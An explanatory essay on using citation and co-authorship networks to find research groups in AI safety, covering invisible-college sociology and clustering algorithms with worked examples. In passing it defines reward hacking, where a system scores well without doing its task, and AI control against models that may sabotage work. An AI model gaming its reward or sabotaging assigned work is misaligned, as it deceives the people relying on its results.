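# Can publication clustering find the research groups within AI safety?

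## AI safety research and the records it leaves

AI safety is the field of research concerned with keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Every paper its researchers publish lists its authors and the earlier works they drew on. Could someone new to the field use only these names and reference lists to work out which researchers form groups? A group here is a set of researchers whose connection can be seen from other evidence, such as belonging to the same programme or saying that they work together. Sociologists of science call a small, informal group spread over several institutions an invisible college.

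### What the researchers study

Researchers disagree about what counts as AI safety. Arb Research, a research firm that reviews the field every year, uses the term for technical work that aims to keep future AI systems from having large unintended bad effects on the world, and leaves out misuse, policy and security. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, use a much broader definition. They reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers and found that the largest share dealt with noise and outliers, where models go wrong because their data contain false labels or small corruptions. In their view, this work continues the older engineering of safe aircraft and medicines, and a definition based on existential risk may exclude the people who do it. The choice of definition matters because it affects which publications a study selects as its corpus. A broad corpus probably includes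 many authors who have never thought of themselves as AI safety researchers.

AI alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with building systems that pursue what people want and checking whether they do. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) trace the safety tradition to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that machines far more intelligent than people could cause a catastrophe. A 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and five colleagues, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned this concern into an engineering agenda of five problems. One was reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing the task. Another was scalable oversight, the supervision of systems whose work people cannot easily check. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025) lists debate between AI systems among the methods for oversight.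 It lists reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, among the methods for teaching values.

### Who writes the papers, and where they put them

AI safety researchers include professors and students, such as those in MIT's Algorithmic Alignment Group, and members of safety teams at AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Others work at non-profit institutes such as Redwood Research and METR, which evaluates AI models, or at the British government's AI Security Institute, which has a large research staff. Fellows on training programmes such as MATS write papers under a mentor, who may work at a company or a university. A few researchers work alone.

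*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field has about 1,100 full-time equivalents, 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The author listed every organisation they could find, including 70 on the technical side. For each one, they looked at the staff page, LinkedIn and the published output, and made what they call "an intuitive guess" at its size. Of the 604 active technical posts, roughly 42% are at non-profits and training programmes, 27% at companies, 23% at universities and 8% in government. The count leaves out people who do safety work only some of the time, and there may be many of them. Arb Research guesses that more than 500 full-time equivalents work on "iterative alignment" alone, the routine tuning of models' behaviour that most AI companies do.

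*How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to read the title and abstract of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three big machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS). The model marked 2,328 of them as AI safety, with 9 in 2019 and 999 in 2026, not yet counting that year's NeurIPS. Only about 600 of the 2,328 had a verified tie to a safety organisation or funder on the authors' list, and in 2026 only 150 out of 954 did. The authors think their search missed about a tenth of the affiliations. Even so, most safety papers at these conferences come from people outside the field's dedicated organisations.

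In the same data, an organisation's paper count depends heavily on how papers are credited. If each paper counts only for the organisation that led it, MATS comes first with 48 papers, followed by Mila, a research institute in Montreal, with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. If a paper counts for every organisation with an author on it, Google DeepMind has 107, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51. DeepMind staff therefore contributed to 65 papers that others led, and a map of research groups should capture such ties.

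Two recent surveys reached more academics than company researchers, though neither covered the whole field. In *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), 70.9% of the 93 safety and ethics researchers who answered worked in academia; the survey team had found most of them through a conference. About half the respondents to the *Expert Survey* (2025) on AI reliability and security held academic positions, and over a quarter did research in industry. According to *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), companies publish fewer papers on generative AI than universities do, but their work on safety and reliability receives an outsized share of the citations. Company papers will therefore tend to sit near the middle of any map based on references.

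AI safety research has no single place of publication. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) note in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* that no peer-reviewed conference is devoted to AI safety alone. Researchers submit their papers to general machine learning conferences or to mixed meetings such as that of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Often the work has already appeared as a preprint on arXiv, on a company's research page, or as a post on the Alignment Forum, a curated site for alignment research, or LessWrong, the broader discussion site linked to it. To assemble 1,780 safety papers, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh expanded an existing collection by manually reviewing the output of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. For its review of 2025, Arb Research searched arXiv for phrases such as "AI alignment" and collected all the papers of about 120 safety researchers.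 According to its *Methodology* page, it also added every Alignment Forum post and every LessWrong post under the heading "AI".

Some AI safety topics barely appear at conferences. One is AI control, the search for ways to get useful work out of a model that may be trying to sabotage it. Redwood Research has about ten people working on it full-time, according to the 2025 headcount, yet the classifier behind *How much of ML research is about AI safety* assigned only 9 of its 2,328 conference papers to the topic.

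### Five papers as a network

Five papers are enough to show how a computer turns names and references into a network: *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*; *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a 2024 study of the field by S. Ahmed and four colleagues; *AI Safety for Everyone*; *Mind the Gap!*; and *Bridging the Gap*. To keep the network small, this example uses only the reference lists of *Mind the Gap!* and *Bridging the Gap*, and leaves out references to works outside the five.

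A network is a set of nodes and the links between pairs of them. In a citation network, the nodes are publications, and two are linked when one cites the other. Roytburg and Miller cite *Concrete Problems*, which makes one link. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite all four other papers, which makes four more.

These five links are direct citations. Co-citation joins two works when a later paper cites both. The four works that *Bridging the Gap* cites form six pairs, so co-citation gives six links. One of the six joins *Concrete Problems* and the Ahmed study, and it would exist even if their authors had never heard of each other. Bibliographic coupling joins two papers that share a reference. In the example it gives one link, between *Mind the Gap!* and *Bridging the Gap*, because both cite *Concrete Problems*.

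*Multiplex coupling* (2026) sets out the arithmetic. Write the references as a matrix R, with a row for each citing paper, a column for each cited work, and a 1 wherever the paper cites the work:

| | *Concrete Problems* | Ahmed study | *AI Safety for Everyone* | *Mind the Gap!* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roytburg and Miller | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Rᵀ is R with its rows and columns swapped. The product RRᵀ compares the rows of R. For the two citing papers, it gives (1×1) + (0×1) + (0×1) + (0×1) = 1, the number of references they share. The product RᵀR compares the columns of R. For *Concrete Problems* and the Ahmed study, it gives (1×0) + (1×1) = 1, the number of papers that cite both.

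*Creativity in Science and the Link to Cited References* (2018) explains that the strength of a coupling link stays the same because reference lists do not change after publication, whereas co-citation links can strengthen whenever a new paper comes out. A paper that appeared last week has references but probably no citations, so co-citation probably cannot place it. This is a serious problem in AI safety, where 43% of the conference papers since 2019 are from 2026. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price drew a related contrast in 1965. According to *Which type of citation analysis generates the most accurate taxonomy* (2015), he thought that direct citation treats every paper as part of a permanent record, while coupling reveals what scientists are working on now.

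Later comparisons support him fairly well. *Multiplex coupling* cites work by Boyack and Klavans which found that coupling represents current research more accurately than co-citation does, and that direct citation classifies large literatures most accurately. These findings concern how well the links sort papers and don't show whether the people who wrote the linked papers know each other.

A co-authorship network represents people more directly. Its nodes are authors, and a link joins two authors who have written a paper together. The five papers have 15 different authors. *Concrete Problems* has six authors, which gives 15 links, and the Ahmed study has five, which gives 10. Roytburg and Miller add one link, and so do Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, whose link has double weight because they wrote two of the papers together. The network has 27 links in total and four unconnected parts.

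Even this small example contains inconsistent names and apparent duplicates. Gyevnár appears as "Balint Gyevnar" of the University of Edinburgh on the 2025 paper and as "Bálint Gyevnár" of Carnegie Mellon University on the 2026 one, so a program that matches names letter by letter will count him as two people. *Bridging the Gap* lists what looks like one work by Ahmed and colleagues three times: as a 2023 working paper, a forthcoming article and a 2024 article. Unless someone merges these entries, the citation network will have seven nodes instead of five.

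A cluster is a set of papers or authors that an algorithm has put together. The simplest algorithm puts two nodes in the same cluster whenever a chain of links connects them. It finds one cluster in the citation network, containing all five papers, and four clusters in the co-authorship network. Neither result helps much in identifying research groups. Roytburg, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh all gave Carnegie Mellon as an address, and all three have written about the rift between AI safety and AI ethics. The co-authorship network separates Roytburg from the other two. The citation network connects all three, but it also connects them to Dario Amodei. The names and references don't show whether the three talk every week or have never met.

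### Who wants such a map

Arb Research wrote its review of AI safety research partly to help new researchers learn what their options are and whom to talk to, and it lists names for many lines of work. The review sorts the field into research agendas. According to the *Methodology* page, an agenda may be defined by similar methods, similar aims, or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". The team drew up these agendas by hand. They also tried automated clustering, but report that "it wasn't very good".

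Funders have a related interest. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, paid for the Arb Research review, and *How much of ML research is about AI safety* counts papers to judge which research deserves priority. Of the conference papers it counts, 120 acknowledge funding from Open Philanthropy, and 10 acknowledge funding from the Long-Term Future Fund, the philanthropic funder with the next-highest number. A funder of that size needs to know whether two applicants with similar plans are independent or belong to one group that is applying twice.

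Journal and conference editors need reviewers who understand a paper and have no stake in it. A co-authorship network lets them rule out an author's past co-authors in seconds, but it doesn't show former mentors, friends who read the draft, or nearby colleagues who have not yet written with the author. An editor with a new manuscript by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh would find no link to Roytburg in the network above, and would have to ask whether one exists.

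## What an invisible college is

In the 1960s, a few sociologists set out to learn whether scientists in one research area talked about their work and formed social groups, or only read each other's papers and never met. Diana Crane, one of those sociologists, recalled this in *How Scientists Communicate* (1989). The idea of such a group was by then three centuries old.

### From a London circle to a mailing list

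The invisible college seems to go back to a circle of learned people who met around 1660 and became the Royal Society of London in 1663. This history comes from *Finding Scientific Communities In Citation Graphs* (Chandrasekharan, Zaka and colleagues, 2020), which clusters immunology papers in search of modern equivalents. Derek de Solla Price revived the idea in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). He suspected that communication would become difficult in a group of more than about 100 people. According to *Taking the Measure of Science* (1981), a review of citation theories, Price went further in 1965 and claimed that social networks account for the networks of papers that citations create. If he was right, someone could use citations between papers to identify groups of researchers.

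In 1966 Price and Donald Beaver published a study of Information Exchange Group No. 1, a group of biochemists who studied oxidative phosphorylation and electron transport, processes by which cells capture energy from food. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had been running Information Exchange Groups since 1961, and Cobb (2017) tells their history in *The prehistory of biology preprints*. A member could send the NIH "any communication whatever", and the NIH would copy it and mail it to the group's other members.

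According to Chandrasekharan and colleagues, Price and Beaver found that the group had 517 members, 62% of them from the United States and the rest from 27 other countries. Its 533 memos carried 1,239 author credits, an average of 2.3 per memo. Two authors per memo was the most common number, and this stayed the same over five years. Most authors contributed to only one memo, while the 30 most active each contributed to six or more and together had at least 180 credits, about a seventh of the total. Price and Beaver concluded that the college had a small nucleus of very active researchers, along with others who collaborated with them only once, that it contained separate groups, and that collaboration was central to it.

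Price and Beaver based these counts on informal memos instead of journal articles. A memo went to people who had joined the group, so it is better evidence of contact than a paper that anyone can find in a library. But Cobb reports that about 80% of memos across all the groups were themselves articles. Journals had already accepted about a third of those, and the rest went out before peer review, as preprints do now.

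Group No. 1 is an odd example of an invisible college. The NIH paid for it, and its chair, the biochemist David Green, had the final say on who could join. It had 517 members, five times as many as Price had thought workable. Cobb gives a lower figure, 386 members after four years, perhaps because the counts refer to different dates. Either way, the nucleus of 30 fits the idea better than the whole mailing list does. A recount would be hard because, according to Cobb, there is no archive of the groups or record of the documents they produced. The NIH shut the scheme down in 1967, after biochemistry and immunology journals refused to publish articles that had circulated as memos.

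Crane combined questionnaires with publication data on 102 authors in mathematics and 221 in rural sociology for her 1972 book *Invisible Colleges*, according to Quality Research International's *Social Research Glossary*. She proposed that scientists in a field form subgroups with strong informal ties, and that a few members have weaker ties to people in other fields, through which new ideas pass in and out. A scientist's position in the college affected how much research they knew about and how quickly they heard of it. Crane later called her model "highly speculative" and said the data had been very limited. The model described how groups change over time, but each study behind it had looked at a single moment. She thought later research had mostly supported the model.

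Gerald Zaltman (1974), in *A note on an international invisible college for information exchange*, identified an invisible college without using citations. He combined data on contacts among high-energy physicists with ratings of their standing as researchers, and found an elite group, spread over several countries, whose members were in fairly frequent contact. Other physicists considered their work the most important in the area.

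Later writers disagreed about how much publications should count. Around 1990 Leah Lievrouw, a communication researcher, defined an invisible college as scholars who share an interest or a goal and communicate informally about it. In 2006 Alesia Zuccala restored the subject and the publications to the definition, describing scholars who work on a common specialty, often publish on it, and communicate both formally and informally even when they work far apart. A map of papers can at most suggest where to look for a college as Lievrouw defines it, while under Zuccala's definition the papers are part of the evidence, though someone still has to look for the informal communication.

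### Five criteria

Together, these accounts give five criteria that an investigator can check separately. The members work on a shared problem, which a specialist can judge from their papers. They know of each other, so each could name most of the others. They have informal contact through drafts, calls, visits or a private chat channel. They work at more than one institution. Finally, the group has a core of people with influence over the specialty, which might be visible in peer ratings like Zaltman's or in who sits on funding panels.

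Many other sets of researchers meet some of these criteria:

| | Shared problem | Mutual awareness | Informal contact | Several institutions | Influential core |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible college | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| People working on one topic | yes | perhaps | perhaps | usually | perhaps |
| Specialty | broadly | in part | in part | yes | usually |
| Co-author team | yes | usually | usually | perhaps | perhaps |
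| Laboratory | often | yes | yes | no | perhaps |
| Community of practice | a shared craft | yes | yes | perhaps | perhaps |

People who work on the same topic may have nothing else in common. A specialty is larger and more settled than an invisible college. It has its own literature, which newcomers learn from, and it can outlast the group that started it. The sociologist Nicholas Mullins studied the phage group, early molecular biologists who worked on viruses that infect bacteria, and developed a model in which a loose network tightens into a close group and then grows into a specialty. According to Quality Research International's description of the model, successful groups disperse, and most groups do not succeed. An algorithm run on the papers of a mature specialty may therefore find the subject long after the college has dispersed.

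Co-authors usually know each other, but those on a physics paper with hundreds of authors may not all have met. Members of a laboratory have plenty of informal contact, but they all have the same employer. A community of practice is a group of people who learn a craft by doing it together, such as the nurses on a hospital ward, and it need not influence anyone else. Chandrasekharan and colleagues look for "colleges or communities of practice" as though either would do, but they would also need evidence of influence to show that a cluster is a college.

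### From papers to people

The working hypothesis of the immunology study is that researchers with common interests will cite relevant papers, especially those by members of their own group. Dense clusters of citations should then reveal the groups. The argument has three premises:

1. Researchers with common interests cite each other.
2. Mutual citation produces dense clusters of papers.
3. The authors of a dense cluster form a community.

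Premises 1 and 2 run from people to papers. Premise 3 runs from papers back to people, and it does not follow from the other two. Suppose a field has 100 topics and an invisible college works on 10 of them. Suppose also that all 10 colleges produce a dense cluster, and so do half of the 90 topics that have no college. An algorithm that detects every dense cluster will find 55, and the chance that any one of them belongs to a college is

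10 / (10 + 45) = 0.18.

The numbers are invented, but in any field where colleges are rarer than busy topics, a method that never misses a college can still be wrong about most of the clusters it finds.

### Do people with common interests cite each other?

To test premise 1, a researcher needs to know both who cites whom and who knows whom. White, Wellman and Nazer (2004), in *Does citation reflect social structure?*, had both for "Globenet", their name for an international group of 16 researchers from seven disciplines, formed in 1993 to study human development. Nazer measured the members' relationships in 1997, and five years later the team collected three decades of citations among them.

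Sixteen people make 240 pairs if A citing B and B citing A count separately. In a summary that Wellman posted, White and colleagues report that 74% of the pairs considered themselves friends or colleagues, and that half collaborated and read each other's work, but a core of 12 pairs dominated the citing. Members cited each other more as they became better acquainted, and those who cited each other also communicated more. But intellectual ties predicted citation better than friendship did. In journal articles, being cited together by other authors strongly predicted whether one member cited another.

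This result may understate the effect of friendship. Nearly everyone in Globenet knew nearly everyone else, so the analysis had little variation in acquaintance to work with. The sample was also very small, at sixteen people.

Kozlowski, Pradier and colleagues (2025), in *Citation proximus*, tested the same idea on 43,467 authors connected with US economics. They compared 264,436 pairs of papers in which one cited the other with about as many random pairs without a citation. For each pair they measured how similar the titles and abstracts were and how many steps of co-authorship separated the authors. The estimated chance of a citation was about 25 percentage points higher if the two papers shared an author than if their authors were six or more steps apart. It was more than 10 points higher if the closest authors had written together before. The effect of similar content was about midway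 between these two, and the fame of the cited authors made much less difference.

About half of the sampled pairs were citing pairs, so these percentages would not apply to two papers picked at random from economics. The order of the effects is more useful. When self-citations are excluded, similar content has a larger effect than having written together, which agrees with the Globenet result.

Other kinds of contact matter too. *Geography, Ties, and Knowledge Flows* (Head, Li and Minondo, 2018) traced mathematicians' careers and recorded who had worked in the same place, who was connected through a doctoral adviser, and who had written together. These ties were strongly associated with citation, even after controlling for subject similarity and article quality.

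The strength of this tendency depends on the field. *A Small World of Citations?* (Wallace, Larivière and Gingras, 2012) compared actual references with random draws from the same specialty. In 1986–95, biochemists cited recent co-authors 155 times as often as chance would predict, and sociologists 35 times as often. For co-authors of co-authors, the figures were about 16 and 3. However, the random draws came from all of biochemistry or sociology, and co-authors nearly always share a much narrower subject. This must explain some of the excess, but we can't tell from the ratios how much.

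Premise 1 therefore holds as a tendency, mostly because people who work on the same thing read the same papers. It fails for colleagues who talk every day but never cite each other. One may build the software another uses for experiments, or two friends may advise each other on unrelated problems. In Globenet, about 178 of the 240 pairs were friends or colleagues, so most of these were not among the 12 pairs that did so much of the citing. A citation map would show few of these relationships.

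A survey article poses the opposite problem, because its author cites hundreds of strangers. If a survey cited all 383 papers that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed for *AI Safety for Everyone*, co-citation would link those papers in 73,153 pairs, and none of those links would be evidence of contact between researchers.

### Influence, rivalry and density

Researchers who cite each other do not always form a distinct cluster in the literature. Suppose the core members of a college have written 20 papers, with 100 citation links among them. Other researchers admire this work, so the papers have another 900 links to papers outside the group, which means 90% of their links lead outside it. Influence is one of the five criteria for an invisible college, but in this case it makes the college much harder to detect than a small group of researchers whom everyone else ignores.

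Rivals cause a different problem, because they may cite each other constantly to disagree. Catalini, Lacetera and Oettl (2015), in *The incidence and role of negative citations in science*, measured how often this happens in immunology, the field that Chandrasekharan and colleagues later clustered. Immunologists classified 15,000 citations by hand, marking those that reported a failure to replicate, a disagreement or an inconsistency. A program trained on these judgements then classified all 762,355 citations in 15,731 articles from the *Journal of Immunology* and marked 18,304 (2.4%) as negative. About 7.1% of the cited papers had received at least one negative citation.

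The true share may be higher. Catalini and colleagues point out that criticism of a theory or method may use subtler language than criticism of a result, and their program may have missed it. Their smaller manual check of mathematics papers gave a rate of 1.7%.

Even a few negative citations can affect a clustering algorithm's results. In 2010 Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman used clusters in citation networks to study when scientists reach consensus. They treated every citation as a positive tie and the absence of citations as disagreement. *Detecting Communities through Network Data* (2012) objects that some citations are hostile and should count as negative ties. It extends the clustering method to include such ties, building on *Community detection in networks with positive and negative links* (2008).

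Suppose two camps have four papers each. Every paper is linked to the other three in its camp, which makes 6 links per camp, and has a hostile link to each of the four papers in the other camp, which adds 16. An algorithm that treats all links alike has no basis for dividing the eight papers, because all 28 possible links between them are present. If it counts the 16 hostile links as negative, the two camps are obvious.

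Whether the camps should be divided depends on what the map is for. Shwed and Bearman wanted to find consensus, so mistaking an attack for agreement was a serious error. Someone looking for an invisible college wants to know who is in contact, and none of the five criteria requires members to agree. Catalini and colleagues found that negative citations were more likely to come from an author's co-authors, or from their co-authors, than from researchers further away in the co-authorship network. They were less likely to come from someone who worked within 150 miles. The team suggests that criticising a local colleague in print may be awkward, or that neighbours settle such things in person. Two rivals who attack each other's results may therefore be in close touch, and two neighbours with no citations between them may have argued in person instead. If those neighbours ended up agreeing, Shwed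 and Bearman's reading of missing citations would be wrong about them too.

### Are the authors of a cluster a community?

Researchers have relied heavily on premise 3. Henry Small helped develop co-citation analysis in the 1970s, and he and his colleagues used clusters of co-cited papers to identify the members of a specialty. According to *Co-Citation Analyses of Science*, an evaluation of their method, the analyst finds a cluster of papers and then looks for everyone who cites at least two of them together in a given year. The method counts those people as the specialty's current members. A doctoral student who has never spoken to anyone in the field would therefore become a member by publishing one paper that cites two papers from the cluster. This may be a fair way to count the people who publish on a subject, but it gives no evidence that they are in contact with each other.

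In 1977, Mullins and his colleagues Lowell Hargens, Pamela Hecht and Edward Kick compared co-citation clusters with the social ties of their authors. Wallace, Gingras and Duhon (2008) cite this study and Crane's book in *A new approach for detecting scientific specialties from raw cocitation networks* when they write that such clusters often turn out to be very similar to invisible colleges. They also warn that "conceptual networks are not social networks", and that methods suited to one may not suit the other. *The cognitive structure of cocitation clusters associated with scientific specialties*, a thesis that returns to biology specialties Mullins and his colleagues had studied, gives one reason for caution. It traces how statements in a cluster's papers relate to each other, and allows for links that contradict an earlier conclusion as well as links that confirm or refine one.

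Pepe (2011), in *The relationship between acquaintanceship and coauthorship in scientific collaboration networks*, made a more direct comparison using co-authorship at a sensor-network research centre spread over five Californian universities. He built a co-authorship network from the centre's 608 papers and their 391 authors. He then sent 388 of these authors a list of names and photographs and asked them to pick out the people they had met and would greet if they ran into them. About half (191) replied.

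The replies gave 4,805 pairs of acquaintances, compared with 1,747 pairs of co-authors. Only 1,134 pairs were both, so a co-authorship network would have missed about three-quarters of the acquainted pairs. Of the co-author pairs, 36% did not appear among the acquaintances.

That 36% is probably too high, and many of the apparent strangers may have known each other. Pepe counted two people as acquainted if either of them said so, so a pair in which neither replied could not be counted as acquainted. If replying was unrelated to whom people wrote with, neither person would have replied in about a quarter of all pairs.

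Pepe also ran the same clustering algorithm on both networks. It found 14 clusters of co-authors and 8 of acquaintances, and they overlapped far more than chance would explain. In the best match, the two clusters had 11 people each and shared 9. Not all of these co-authors had written with each other, but nearly all of them knew each other. This is good evidence that co-authorship clusters can follow real social circles. But it comes from a single centre, where everyone was already connected to everyone else, and an algorithm working on a whole literature would not have that help. People could also count as acquainted with very little contact. Of the 4,621 relationships for which people said how often they were in touch, nearly half were "rarely or never".

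Citation clusters are weaker evidence of an invisible college than co-author clusters. Wallace and colleagues note that two research groups may work on the same topics and cite each other without sharing a co-author. Their papers could form one dense citation cluster even if the two groups had never communicated.

A company team raises the last difficulty, because premise 3 is true of it. Suppose six people at one company publish ten papers, and each paper cites all the team's earlier ones. That makes 45 links, the most that ten papers can have, so any sensible algorithm will group them. The six share a problem and talk every day, but they are a laboratory and not an invisible college, because they all work in the same place. The affiliations on the papers would usually show this. But if two of the six were MATS fellows and gave their home universities as addresses, the team would appear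 to span three institutions.

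## How an algorithm divides a literature into clusters

The company team's ten papers are easy to cluster, but most papers link to only a few others in their corpus, so a literature can be divided in many plausible ways. Clustering methods use different definitions of a good division, and a reading list scores higher on some measures than a group of papers that all cite each other.

### A tight group and a reading list

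Conductance measures how well a cluster is separated from the rest of the network. It is the number of links that leave the cluster divided by the sum of its members' link counts, so lower values mean better separation. For example, a cluster of four papers that all link to each other has six inside links. If one of the papers also links to a paper outside the cluster, the sum is 13, because each inside link adds two, one for each end, and the outside link adds one. The conductance is therefore 1/13, or about 0.077.

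Suppose a survey cites seven papers that have no links to each other, and one of these eight papers has a link to the outside. The seven inside links add 14 to the sum and the outside link adds one, so the conductance is 1/15, or 0.067. By this measure, the survey and its references make a better cluster than the tight group. Conductance does not depend on how the links inside a cluster are arranged.

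The minimum cut, which is the smallest number of links whose removal splits a cluster in two, distinguishes the tight group from the reading list. Each paper in the tight group has three links to the others, and splitting the group requires removing at least three links. Removing one link splits the reading list, because each reference is linked only to the survey. Readers can't tell these two clusters apart if a study reports only conductance.

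### Scoring a whole division

Conductance and minimum cut describe one cluster at a time. Modularity, which Mark Newman and Michelle Girvan introduced in 2004, scores a division of the whole network. It compares the share of links that fall inside clusters with the share that would fall there by chance:

Q = Σ [ e/m − (K/2m)² ]

The sum runs over all clusters. For each cluster, e is the number of links inside it and K is the sum of its members' link counts. The whole network has m links. The second term is the probability that a link would fall inside the cluster if every link were cut in half and the halves were joined at random. Each half belongs to the cluster with probability K/2m, so both halves of a new link belong to it with probability (K/2m)².

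Take two of the tight groups, with one link between them and no others. The network has 13 links, and K is 13 for each group:

Q = 2 × [ 6/13 − (13/26)² ] = 0.423

Putting all eight papers in one cluster gives a score of 0. Moving one paper into the wrong group gives 0.166 if that paper has no links to the other group. The division a person would choose gets the highest score.

The Constant Potts Model (CPM) leaves chance out and subtracts a fixed amount for every pair of papers in a cluster:

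H = Σ [ e − γ × n(n − 1)/2 ]

Here n is the number of papers in the cluster, so n(n − 1)/2 is the number of pairs. The researcher chooses γ, called the resolution. Traag, Waltman and van Eck describe γ as a sort of threshold in *From Louvain to Leiden* (2019): the share of possible links that exist should be at least γ inside a cluster and lower than γ between clusters.

For the two tight groups, H is 12 − 12γ if they stay separate and 13 − 28γ if they merge. Keeping them separate gives the higher H when γ is above 1/16, because only one of the 16 possible links between the groups exists. Adding the seventh reference to the survey's cluster brings in one link and seven new pairs, so the whole reading list stays together only if γ is below 1/7 (ignoring the outside link). At a resolution of 0.1, the tight group and the reading list both come out as clusters. At 0.4, the tight group is still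 whole, but only two of the references remain in the survey's cluster. A high resolution can therefore break up reading lists, but it will also break up a real group whose members cite each other only occasionally.

### The Leiden algorithm and Markov clustering

Modularity and CPM only score divisions, so a program has to search for one that scores well. Finding the division with the highest modularity is NP-hard, which means nobody knows an efficient way to do it for every large network. Programs instead look for a good division by trying changes and keeping those that improve the score.

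The most popular of these was the Louvain algorithm. It starts with every paper in its own cluster and moves papers one at a time to whichever neighbouring cluster raises the score most. When no move raises the score, it treats each cluster as a single node and repeats the process on the smaller network. Traag and his co-authors found a serious flaw in Louvain. Suppose one paper is the only connection between two halves of a cluster, and Louvain moves it elsewhere. The halves are now disconnected, but moving any one of the remaining papers may not raise the score, so they all stay in the same cluster. Once that cluster has become a single node, Louvain can't split it. In the team's experiments, up to 25% of Louvain's clusters were badly connected, and up to 16% were in separate pieces.

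The Leiden algorithm adds a step to prevent this. After moving the papers, it splits each cluster back into single papers and merges only those that are well connected to the rest of the cluster. It chooses each merger partly at random, with bigger improvements more likely to be chosen. It then builds the smaller network from these refined pieces, so it can still separate them later. Traag and colleagues prove that every cluster Leiden returns is connected.

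A connected cluster may still be only weakly connected. In the best possible CPM division, splitting a cluster into parts of a and b papers must remove at least γ × a × b links. With γ at 0.01 and a cluster of 50 papers, cutting off one paper must remove at least 0.01 × 1 × 49 = 0.49 links, so each paper is guaranteed only one link to the rest of the cluster.

Markov clustering, developed by Stijn van Dongen, follows an imaginary reader who wanders from paper to paper along the links, rather than maximising a score. It assumes that the reader will tend to stay inside a cluster. In the earlier example of two tight groups, suppose the reader starts at one of the two papers that connect them. The reader can follow any of that paper's four links or, as the method usually allows, stay put, so each of the five options has a probability of 0.2.

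The method then alternates two operations. Expansion calculates how likely the reader is to be at each paper after twice as many steps. After two steps, the probability that the reader is in the other group is still 0.2, but it is now spread over four papers. Inflation raises each paper's probability to a power, usually 2, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This favours the papers where the reader was already likely to be, so the probability of being in the other group drops to 0.065. The method repeats both operations until the probabilities stop changing, by which time the reader has no chance of crossing to the other group. Using a higher power for inflation produces smaller clusters.

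A reader who starts at one of the survey's references can usually go only to the survey, so Markov clustering tends to keep a survey's references together too. The immunology study also found tree-shaped clusters of this sort.

### Clusters in networks without groups

All these methods return clusters from almost any network that has links. With CPM, two linked papers score 1 − γ in the same cluster and 0 in separate clusters, so any resolution γ below 1 produces at least one cluster of two or more papers. Markov clustering runs until every paper is assigned to a cluster. Modularity selects the highest-scoring of an enormous number of possible divisions, and some of these will score above chance by luck.

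A ring of 30 papers shows how large this effect can be. Each paper links only to the one before it and the one after it, so no part of the ring differs from any other. Cut it into five stretches of six papers, and each stretch has 5 inside links and a K of 12:

Q = 5 × [ 5/30 − (12/60)² ] = 0.633

That is far above the 0.423 of the two tight groups. A high modularity alone is therefore no evidence of groups.

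Researchers can judge a clustering's score by comparing it with scores from a null model. The usual null model rewires the links at random while keeping each paper's number of links, and the researcher then clusters the rewired network in the same way. If the real network scores no higher than many rewired versions, chance alone could explain its clusters. Modularity already includes a term for chance, but that term gives the expected score of one fixed division. Clustering the rewired networks shows how high the best division can score when the links are random.

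*Statistical Mechanics of Community Detection* warns that "all clustering procedures will find clusters even when applied to random data", though later tests suggest that this is a little too strong. *Community detection algorithms* (2009) tested several methods on random networks of 1,000 nodes. Infomap, which looks for areas where a random walker tends to linger, put all the nodes in one cluster unless they had very few links. *Emergence of network communities driven by local rules* (Vazquez, 2025) compared simulated networks with rewired versions. Modularity found at least two clusters in every network of ten or more nodes, rewired or not. In the rewired networks, a version of Infomap corrected for random variation found only one cluster. So did a stochastic block model, which fits a statistical model of which nodes link to each other, as long as it allowed nodes to have different numbers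 of links.

Beating the null model still doesn't show that a network contains groups. In one of Vazquez's simulations, each new node attaches to an existing node picked at random and then to one of that node's neighbours, much as an author finds a paper and then looks up one of its references. All the nodes are alike, and the rule doesn't assign them to groups. Yet nearly every such network with more than 100 nodes had at least two clusters, and networks of 100,000 nodes had about 197 on average. The rewired versions had one. Vazquez concludes that clusters can emerge from local growth alone. In a real literature, authors who follow references could produce clusters that pass the rewiring test, even if they had no contact with each other.

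### Small groups in large networks

Modularity also has the opposite fault of missing groups that exist. Fortunato and Barthélemy described this problem, known as the resolution limit, in *Resolution limit in community detection*. In a ring of tight groups, each with a single link to the next, modularity is higher when neighbouring groups are merged if the ring is long enough. *Scalable detection of statistically significant communities and hierarchies, using message-passing for modularity* (2014) gives figures for 24 groups of five. The correct division scores 0.8674, and merging the groups into 12 pairs scores 0.8712. With groups of four, merging gives the higher score once the ring has more than 14 groups.

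This happens because the number of links expected by chance between any two groups falls as the network grows. For groups with link counts K₁ and K₂, the expected number is K₁K₂/2m. When it is below one, even a single link between the groups exceeds it. *Community detection in graphs* (2009) explains that two linked groups will therefore score better merged if each has a K below roughly √(2m).

In a large citation database, that limit is very high. Park, Tabatabaee and colleagues (2023), in *Well-Connected Communities in Real-World and Synthetic Networks*, clustered the Open Citations network, which has 75 million publications and 1.36 billion links. Here √(2m) is about 52,000. At the network's average of 36 links per publication, a single citation between two groups of 1,400 papers each could cause the algorithm to merge them. The limit is lower in a corpus restricted to one field. With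 20,000 links, it is 200, or about 20 papers with ten links each. Even then, the algorithm might merge a research group's 15 papers with a neighbouring cluster.

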